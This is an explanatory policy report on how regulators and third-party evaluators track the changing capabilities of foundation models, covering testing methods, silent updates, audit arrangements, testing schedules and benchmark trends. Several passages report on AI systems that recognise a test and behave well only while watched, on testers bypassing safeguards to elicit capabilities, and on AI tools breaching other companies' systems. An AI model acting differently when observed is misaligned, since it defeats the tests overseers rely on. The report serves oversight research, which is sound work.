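# How regulators track changing foundation model capabilities, and what third-party evaluators add

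## What regulators have to keep track of, and who can help

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are well-known families. A single model can write text, answer medical questions and produce working software, and hundreds of products from other companies may run on it. EU law has a near-equivalent term, "general-purpose AI model". Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, according to the definition that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

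Regulators want to know what foundation models can do because some of it is dangerous. A model that helps programmers find flaws in their software can also help a criminal find them. Nobody can work out a model's capabilities from its design. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that general-purpose systems tend to have capabilities their developers neither intended nor forecast. Engineers in aerospace and medicine can use theory to generalise from a test to ordinary use. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no theory of comparable strength for foundation models in *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on published research and interviews with 16 experts. Knowledge of a model's capabilities therefore comes from testing it, and goes out of date when the tests no longer apply.

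### What a capability test measures

A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, such as the tools, instructions and computing budget it has. Testers evaluate a capability by setting the model tasks and scoring the results. The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme, which is quick to repeat and makes models easy to compare. Other tests have the model operate a computer. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one format the UK government uses, in which testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system and see whether the model can find it. Experts may also probe a model by hand, which is called red teaming, and researchers may compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

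In that definition, what a model can do depends heavily on the conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute borrows three categories from Lee Sharkey and colleagues (2023) that illustrate this. A model's contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the tools and access it already has. Its reachable capabilities include what it could go on to do. For example, an agent with a web browser and a payment card might buy a tool it lacks. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any tools at all. A regulator usually wants to know about more than the sample of behaviour a tester observes in one set-up.

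Elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance, narrows the gap. The AI Security Institute's testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on the task, break its safeguards, and build software that gives it tools and feeds its results back to it. The institute says it still has a long way to go before it could claim to get the best performance a well-motivated user might get. Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score. A low score in one area may not carry over to another, since the institute found that performance varied greatly between kinds of cyber task.

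Regulators also need to know exactly what was tested. The public usually reaches a model through filters that block some requests and answers, and through tools such as calculators and search engines. Government testers often want a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because they want to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A failure on a task shows only that the model failed in the set-up tested, so a useful result specifies the snapshot (a fixed version of the model that others can identify and test again), the software around it, the tools, and the amount of elicitation.

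A capable model is not necessarily dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish tests of what a model can do from tests of what it is inclined to do, which they call alignment evaluations and expect to be harder to build. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues' cautious rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Applying this rule depends on measuring capabilities accurately and noticing when they change.

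### Three ways capability changes

Capabilities change most obviously when a developer releases a new model. When Google released Gemini 1.5, it also announced a new benchmark for questions about long videos, because the existing ones covered only clips of less than three minutes. A regulator who re-ran the old tests would have learned nothing about the new ability. But a release at least comes with an announcement, so regulators know there is something to test.

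Developers also alter systems that are already in service. They may change the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, or leave the weights alone and rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), loosen a filter, attach a tool, or change the routing, which decides which of several models handles a request. For example, connecting a deployed chatbot to web search doesn't change its weights, but the system can now fetch a notice about a software flaw published that morning. The AI Security Institute lists new tools of this kind among the changes that should prompt fresh tests, along with longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. Customers make changes too. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that small alterations to an application, including a customer's own extra training, can shift behaviour unpredictably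 and may override built-in safety features.

Outsiders may never learn of a silent update, which is a change that affects a deployed system's behaviour and that the developer does not publicly disclose. To know whether an earlier evaluation result still applies, they need a chain of custody, which is a link they can check between the system that testers evaluated and the system that users now get.

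Finally, people can get better at using a model that has not changed. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, could significantly improve its performance. Earlier test results were correct only for the older ways of prompting it. New software for running models as agents can also make test results outdated, as can new ways of getting round safeguards. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a paper on outside scrutiny of large language models, concludes that a model that seemed harmless at release might prove more dangerous years later. This kind of change is the hardest for a regulator to track, because it has no release date or change log and the developer may not know about it either.

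It is hard to write a rule that catches all of this. Shevlane and colleagues suggested measuring the size of an update by the amount of additional training, as a share of the original, or by the improvement on key benchmarks. A training measure would miss a new tool or a better prompt, since neither involves training. Benchmark scores would reflect them only if somebody reran the tests with the new tool or prompt.

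### Evaluation, audit, re-assessment and surveillance

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. Of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed, two saw evaluation as part of an audit and two saw the reverse. They agreed more about what each examines. Evaluation concerns the behaviour of a model or system. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard; it may include model tests, but it can also cover how the company makes decisions. An auditor who wants to know whether a company followed its own safety policy before a release needs records and interviews at least as much as access to the model.

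A re-assessment repeats a capability or risk assessment, either on a schedule or after a defined change. The AI Security Institute proposes testing on three occasions: when a model overtakes the previous best, when a deployed system changes significantly, and when outside research makes new capabilities available to users. These occasions match the three ways capability changes fairly closely. Not every round has to be a full one. In the scheme the institute was piloting, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results trigger one to two weeks of partly manual work, and the deepest assessments take several weeks. The institute says it is an open question whether the automated tests reliably flag what the deeper assessments would find.

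Once a test's questions are in circulation, developers may train models on them, by accident or on purpose, and scores from repeating the test then mean little. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and suggest that testers keep some evaluations private.

Surveillance is the continuing collection of information about a model in use, such as incident reports, usage data and repeated probes. It is especially useful because it can reveal things nobody thought to test for. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs, then design new evaluations based on what they see. Surveillance alone is a poor measure of capability, because users do not systematically look for the model's limits, but it can help testers decide what to examine.

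### Who does the checking

A developer's own test team learns the most about a model because it knows how the model works, has access that no outside customer gets, and can test during training. Shevlane and colleagues say there is no substitute for this internal testing. But the team can normally only recommend that the company delay a release, and where no law applies, the company decides how much of the findings to share. Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on internal testing alone. Companies have hidden bad news before, as tobacco firms did when they concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. Foundation models also might do so many different things that even an honest developer will miss some of them.

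Third-party evaluators are organisations or individuals, independent of the developer, that test a model or check the developer's claims. Some work for the developer under contract, some are appointed by a government, and others, such as academics and journalists, choose their own subjects and may have no more access than any customer. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access to non-public systems and records, and so sees far more. None of these evaluators has legal powers of its own. Their independence is a matter of degree. Anderljung and colleagues list the decisions that a developer would have to give up some control over: who does the work, who pays them, which questions they may pursue, what access they get, and who hears the results. Access may be the most important, since whoever controls it can in effect block the evaluation.

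Government testing institutes are public bodies that test models but usually cannot compel access or order changes. The AI Security Institute is the leading example. It can use national security information in its tests, which private evaluators mostly cannot. For everything else, it depends on developers' cooperation. It says it needs a version of the model without the usual refusals, the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further, regular conversations with the developer's technical staff, and enough time to test before release.

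A regulator is a public body with legal powers over developers. The EU AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require changes, up to withdrawal from the market, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can request access down to the source code. Independent experts may carry out the evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Fines back these powers, and no other body on this list can compel developers to answer. The regulator still has to know what to ask for, and the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

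### From voluntary testing to legal powers

Most of these ideas had been published by the end of 2023. Shevlane and colleagues urged policymakers to track dangerous capabilities, require external audits of highly capable systems and build evaluation into deployment rules. They also wanted reviews to continue as long as a model was in use. Anderljung and colleagues asked for at least six months of outside scrutiny before release, the same time OpenAI's GPT-4 had spent in pre-release evaluation. Governments were also acting, through voluntary cooperation. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million, and 15 companies signed White House commitments that included testing by outsiders. The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, began building its testing team in November 2023. It agreed to test jointly with a new American counterpart, and Japan, Singapore,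 France and Canada announced institutes of their own.

Since then, Europe and the United States have taken different approaches. The EU's duties on model developers applied from August 2025 and became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California and other US states passed their own laws, but federal testing stayed voluntary. Under a June 2026 executive order, participating developers give the government up to 30 days with certain models before selected partners receive them. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The administration settled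 the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The administration did not publish those details, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the American institute, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

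### What the evidence has to settle

How quickly knowledge of a model goes out of date depends on what changes its capabilities. If capabilities change mainly when new models appear, a regulator can time its tests to releases. But if much of the change comes from altered services and better techniques, the results of even a careful test at release will become outdated without anyone noticing, and ongoing monitoring matters more.

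A regulator can also check only so much, because a thorough assessment takes weeks and the system may change the day after it ends. Outside evaluators could take on some of that work. Whether they should depends on whether their findings are sound, given who grants them access and who pays them, and on whether anybody acts on those findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees reported that evaluations did not always change what companies did or released.

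## Theory: who should test, and how often

### What developers know and regulators don't

A developer knows what went into its model's training data, what its internal tests found and which version its customers are using, but a regulator starts without this information. The regulator may also lack people who know what to ask for, since most expertise in the safety of the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out.

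The gap would matter less if developers and the public wanted the same things. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, draw on an old argument from the economics of safety that whoever carries out a risky activity knows the most about the risk but may still spend too little on understanding or reducing it. With foundation models, much of the harm could fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Developers don't know everything either, because any record of what happens when a hospital or bank uses a model stays with that institution, and often nobody keeps one.

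An outside test should narrow the gap, but how far depends on who controls the test. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely do at present. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the matter, but the industry's own account is similar. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, says they may bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That could be sensible, but it also lets the developer judge what is meaningful, pick the model snapshot, decide how long the testers get, and hold the test before the last round of changes.

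An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient with that developer, and many evaluators are small enough for one client to matter, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Payment can distort results even when every evaluator is honest, because evaluators differ in how strict they are, and if developers are free to choose among them, the lenient ones will get more of the work. A later section covers field experiments that test this reasoning on auditors in other industries.

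When a developer can suppress unfavorable test results, the favorable ones it publishes are weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a test misses a dangerous capability three times in ten. If a developer whose model has that capability commissions three such tests from evaluators whose errors are independent, it has about a 66% chance of getting at least one clean result. It can then publish that result and withhold the others. Readers cannot correct for this unless they know how many tests the developer commissioned.

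Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from choosing the evaluators they pay. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, and an administrator that neither developers nor evaluators control would assign an evaluator to each job. There is a precedent in American drug regulation, where company fees have helped pay for the government's safety reviews since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out minimum conditions for evaluators, including full editorial control and no payment that depends on the outcome. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American digital rights group, asks auditors to state which version of a system they examined, because there can be no chain of custody without that information.

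A pooled fund does not by itself give evaluators access to models. According to literature reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Only a public body with legal powers can change that, which raises the question of how much of the testing it should do itself.

### Dividing the work between public and private bodies

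In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for guidance in nine existing auditing regimes, most of them American. The cases include aircraft certification, nuclear plant cybersecurity, radio devices, medical software and companies' annual reports.

Choosing who tests involves a trade-off between independence and efficiency. A public body has fewer conflicts of interest, but it is slow to hire and reassign staff. A private auditor that the audited company selects is more flexible but has a reason to be lenient. An auditor that a public body appoints falls somewhere in between. Independence matters more if nobody understands the risk well, if a failure would hurt outsiders, if checking a claim is expensive and intrusive, or if the evidence would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Efficiency matters more if there are a great many products to check.

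Stein and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Policymakers first ask how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor it appoints should conduct it. They then ask who already has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently, and finally choose the auditor that best fits both answers. The nine regimes roughly follow this pattern. Public bodies are heavily involved in auditing aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity, where the stakes are high and there are few firms. Private parties do most of the auditing of radio devices, which are far too numerous for an agency to test and individually pose little potential harm.

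Who should test a foundation model depends on the kind of test. Some tests need white-box access, which lets testers examine a model's internal workings, or gray-box access, which lets them examine only part of those workings. Where such tests concern critical risks such as biological weapons, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved, alone or with experts they appoint. Private auditors under public oversight could audit a company's governance and most of its security, and could run standard benchmarks, which need only black-box access (the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs).

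Even this partial role would take hundreds of auditing staff in the United States or the EU, by the paper's rough estimate, with up to a dozen needed to gather evidence on a single threat. At a dozen per threat, the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit could look into three threats at a time.

The procedure is useful for deciding who should do what, but the evidence for it is weak. Stein and colleagues ranked the industries with rough proxies, such as the number of Google News results as a measure of public concern, and did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. They assume that a regime will be effective if its auditors suit its risks. That is plausible, but it is also much of what a policymaker would want to find out. They suggest that a public body might manage the volume of work because so few companies build the most advanced models. This is reasonable if each model needs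 only one assessment, but several a year would increase the volume, and by the paper's logic some of the work would then move to private auditors.

### Regulatory markets

A more ambitious proposal would hand private bodies much of the regulating as well as the testing. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) set it out when Clark, now at Anthropic, worked at OpenAI. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023; since revised) developed the idea.

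The government first sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve that outcome. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and can switch. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, builds the tests and checks compliance. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a private regulator that falls short. In principle, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because they must all meet the same public goals. Under self-regulation, the industry sets the goals as well as the detailed requirements.

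Creating a market is meant to attract money and talent. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation's budget was about $6 billion, while Google's parent company alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Hadfield and Clark think governments will never build testing technology as fast as companies build AI, and that investors might pay for it if the law guaranteed customers. Governments would also have fewer organizations to oversee, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

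Their worked example is a market in red teaming for biological weapons risk. The government announces a date by which every developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group licenses companies based on whether their methods justify high confidence that a model would not significantly help a terrorist produce dangerous toxins, and it revises what counts as "high confidence" as it learns more.

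A government can count car accidents to see whether a private regulator is doing its job, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to find out which red-teaming company was too lenient. The expert group therefore has to judge the companies' methods, which requires much of the same expertise that the government was supposed to be short of.

Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that if developers can choose and pay their overseers, competition will push overseers towards leniency. This happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks took their securities to whichever agency would give them the best rating. Licensing the overseers is supposed to prevent this, but it requires a public body that can second-guess technical judgments and resist powerful firms, which governments are said to lack. If they had one, they would have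 much less reason to outsource oversight.

Hadfield and Clark anticipated much of this. They blame the rating agencies' failure on weak oversight, because the law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes and no government body formally supervised them. They draw a similar lesson from the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, where the US aviation regulator relied on the company to certify much of its own work and lacked the money to check it properly. They also argue that private regulators would have an interest in exposing a rival that won business by cheating. But they concede that a market cannot supply political will, and that governments would still need technical staff of their own. They also accept that competition could fail if only two or three companies build a given type of AI, and the market for the most advanced models is close to that.

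The value of third-party evaluators depends largely on whether they are easier to check than the models themselves, which is probably true for some purposes. A government can give an evaluator a model that it knows has a dangerous capability, without disclosing this, and see whether the evaluator finds it. But someone has to build that model and know what a competent evaluator would find.

How the government pays overseers also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model regulatory markets. A private regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods, and AI companies observe the choice before deciding whether to behave safely. In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch is self-defeating. Good regulators deter unsafe behaviour, so they have nobody to catch and no income to cover their higher costs. They stop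 investing, and the companies go back to taking risks. The paper's alternative, called vigilant incentives, works better in the model. Under this scheme, the government always pays a regulator unless the regulator missed something it should have found.

This result depends on the government finding out about the misses, which still requires public expertise. The simulations also had 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. With only a handful of each, they would know each other well and could collude more easily.

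Weil would replace the overseers with insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that underestimated a risk would pay for it in claims. Fire insurers had a similar incentive when they backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, in 1894. Insurers would also have a reason to keep monitoring developers after a policy starts, and could reassess a developer that begins a major training run or releases a model's weights. Weil acknowledges that a catastrophe might cost more than any insurer could pay. An insurer has little reason to price risks correctly if the losses would bankrupt it anyway, so the worst risks would still need public oversight.

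The pooled fund is another solution. Developers that cannot choose their evaluator cannot reward a lenient one, but they also cannot reward a faster or cleverer one, which was the point of having a market. The fund's administrator would have to reward good evaluators instead, by giving more work to those whose findings hold up. California has adopted a licensing scheme for these private bodies, which Americans now call independent verification organisations, but it does not require developers to use them.

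### How often to test

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that developers repeat a light version of the risk assessment before any large update and also regularly, "e.g., every 3 months", taking account of new ways to get more out of a deployed model. If a model's risk level had changed, the developer would tighten its safeguards or, if necessary, withdraw the model, so it would need to be able to do that at short notice. Outside testers should be able to assess proposed changes quickly, before the developer makes them.

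The paper offers three months only as an example, without deriving it, and says that "large update" would need a more precise definition. Still, it makes sense to test both on a schedule and after large updates. Testing after an update catches changes to the model, and scheduled testing gives testers a chance to pick up techniques that users have discovered since the last round.

Approval regimes put most of the effort before release, since a company cannot sell a product until a regulator agrees that the evidence shows it is safe. American drug law moved in this direction after 1937, when a company sold a liquid medicine that it had checked for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died. The law that followed made companies submit evidence of safety, although it gave the regulator only 60 days to reject a drug, a limit Congress extended to 180 days in 1962.

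*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the American system for certifying aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. Permission to release the model would depend on the results and come with conditions on deployment and on what the developer had to do afterwards.

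Requiring approval before release deals with the information gap more directly than repeat testing does, because the developer has to produce the evidence, and the product stays off the market if that evidence is poor. But *Certified Safe* lists serious obstacles. Nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments for all of them, and a developer might use a model internally without waiting for approval. Unlike an aircraft, an AI service can also gain new abilities when users find better ways to prompt it. Approval can cover changes that the developer plans, but other changes need continued testing.

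### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what a testing schedule achieves. It is this report's own illustration, and the inputs are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that material changes to a system arrive at random, at an average rate of r per month. Testers start a test every T months, on the system as it stands that day, and the results take d months. The latest result is then always between d and d + T months out of date. The chance that nothing has changed in a period of a months is exp(−ra). Averaging this over all the ages between d and d + T gives the share of time in which the latest result still describes the current system. For the rest of the time, it describes an outdated one:

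share of time outdated = 1 − exp(−rd) × (1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT)

With one material change every three months on average, the results are as follows.

| How often tests start | Outdated if results are immediate | Outdated if results take a month |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 75% | 82% |
| Quarterly | 37% | 55% |
| Monthly | 15% | 39% |

A regulator with yearly tests would be relying on an outdated result about three-quarters of the time, even if results arrived immediately. Testing more often and getting results faster both help a lot. With quarterly tests and a month's delay, the regulator's latest result would be outdated 55% of the time. Tripling the number of tests would reduce this to 39%, while keeping quarterly tests but getting the results immediately would reduce it to 37%. As long as results take a month, more testing can't reduce it below 28%, because the system has had at least a month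 to change since it was tested.

This is an argument for light assessments, even though they find less. If each round took two weeks, as the AI Security Institute's automated round can, the results of quarterly tests would be outdated about 46% of the time.

Notice of changes can matter even more. If the developer reports each material change as it happens and testers start work that day, they run four tests a year on average, the same as on a quarterly schedule. But if results take a month, the latest one is outdated 28% of the time instead of 55%. The developer's reports also tell the regulator when it is relying on an outdated result. If the developer instead gave a month's notice before each material change, testers could finish before it took effect, and the share would fall to zero. This would be a simple form of approval regulation, and it would delay every material change by a month.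 Neither arrangement covers unannounced updates or techniques that users discover. To catch those, a regulator would need another trigger for testing, such as a shift in the system's behaviour under repeated probes.

The calculation treats all changes alike, though their effects differ. Most updates probably don't affect whether a model can help with a biological weapon, so an outdated result may still be right, but one update in twenty might matter enormously. The right value of r therefore depends on the capability, and nobody knows it for changes that developers don't disclose. Changes may also cluster, for example around a major release. The formula then overstates the problem, because five changes in a week make a result outdated only once.

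This calculation also assumes that tests are always right, which is optimistic. Suppose a system has a dangerous capability and a test has an even chance of finding it. Quarterly tests with immediate results describe the current system 63% of the time, but the regulator would have a result that was both current and correct only about 32% of the time. Testing more often would not help if the test kept missing the same capability. A regulator with a fixed budget has to choose between testing often and testing well, which favours tiered testing of the kind the AI Security Institute was piloting.

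### For and against relying on third parties

Government agencies find it hard to test frequently and at short notice, which is a major argument for using outsiders. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, had long favoured muddling through, with governments reacting to each new system as it arrived. In September 2026 Leicht argued that this approach needs "time between surprises", and that the US government was running out of that time. Within a few weeks, experts had issued warnings, groups of hacking agents had carried out attacks, and an unreleased model had made a mathematical breakthrough, all while Congress was in recess.

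Leicht wants the government to give third-party evaluators secure access to the leading developers so they can investigate incidents and continuously monitor safety practices. Evaluators have skills that the government lacks, and can hire faster. Several departments are fighting over who should run AI policy, and outside evaluators could work for whichever wins, whereas expertise built inside a losing department might go unused. Developers' staff already know and talk to evaluators. Putting government officials inside private companies would be intrusive, and Leicht sees evaluators as a layer of separation between the government and the companies.

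Some of these points are specific to Washington in 2026. A regulator with a settled role, such as the EU AI Office, has less need for a body that can survive disputes over jurisdiction. The argument about skills applies more widely, but Leicht admits that few organisations are close to being able to do the whole job. The closest is METR, an American non-profit.

A badly designed system of third-party assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The paper cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

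An audit could end up protecting the company. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets companies that pass verification use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That gives them a reason to take part, but even a narrow or outdated test could then help the company defend itself and make the case harder for the person suing it. Weil adds that a full legal shield would encourage developers to do only what earns it. The risk grows with the gap between what an evaluator checked and what courts and customers think it checked. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore limit each finding to a stated version, use and setting, and require a new review when the developer updates the model.

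The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the closeness between evaluators and developers. Leicht sees it as an advantage, because an evaluator would learn little from a safety team that wouldn't talk openly in front of a stranger. The Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, sees a risk of "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share friends, careers and ideas about which risks matter. Rotating evaluators would help, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, which takes time when the systems keep changing.

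Leicht replies that capture is a bigger danger while developers can still choose whether to let evaluators in, and that evaluators with a government mandate could be less friendly. This seems right about access and repeat business, since a developer could no longer punish a harsh report by denying access. But a mandate would not remove shared assumptions. Leicht accepts that evaluators would keep some blind spots and that the government would need enough capacity of its own to oversee them, and calls this an open problem.

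## Test results: how fast capability moves and how much depends on the test

The worked example had to assume a rate of change, but years of test scores for new models show that the best ones have improved quickly, and faster since late 2024. Scores also depend heavily on the test. The same model can look more than a year further ahead if testers grade it by a different rule.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

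Most benchmarks are useful for comparing models only for a while, because at first nearly every model fails and later nearly every model passes. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires linking old benchmarks to new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

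expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. For example, WeirdML (unusual machine learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

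Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from scores alone. If models that have taken two benchmarks consistently do worse on the first, the first must be harder. This makes it possible to compare a model that has taken only the first with one that has taken only the second. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

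In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that models not trained to reason this way had been gaining 6 points a year. The newer trend pointed to about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score was at the top of the interval and came about five months early.

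Thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every seven or eight weeks. The AI Security Institute's proposal to test whenever a model overtakes the previous best would therefore mean about seven rounds a year, and the Institute's deepest assessments take several weeks each. Some of the records were tiny, such as GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5, which was far less than the margin of error. A regulator could save effort by starting a full round only when the record has risen by five points, which at the recent rate happens about every four months, but a jump in one dangerous skill might not show up in a general index.

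Regulators should be careful about writing an index value into a rule. Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results come in, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has retested it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, but by November Epoch AI's figure was 169.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR, which Leicht thinks is the evaluator closest to being able to do the government's monitoring, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

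METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to get from success rates to hours. METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Testers can also calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter. If b were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks.

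The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A model succeeds about half the time across tasks at its horizon, but not on each one. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A regulator who wants to know about one dangerous task therefore can't tell from the horizon how reliably the model would do it.

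*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that, according to METR's November update, the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

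The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same approach for hacking, but sets the bar at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Two models that it tested afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The difference between these doubling times is larger than it may look:

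| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | Mostly software | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AISI, made in November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, made in November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A plan based on AISI's first estimate would have allowed for models completing tasks almost three times as long after a year. Three months after publishing that estimate, AISI put the yearly increase at almost six times.

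Regulators can trust the growth rate more than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

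Short-term changes are especially hard to measure. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 in a quarter. METR (2026) estimates that a single measurement could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for recent models, so one quarter's progress is no bigger than the error on one measurement. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because many of the errors affect all models alike, but a regulator would still need results from several models over about a year to tell whether progress had sped up.

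Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and models are weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. METR had earlier found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. The trend measures work close to finding a flaw in a program, so the published doubling times are a poor guide to how well models can run a long fraud against a suspicious victim.

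### How benchmarks wear out

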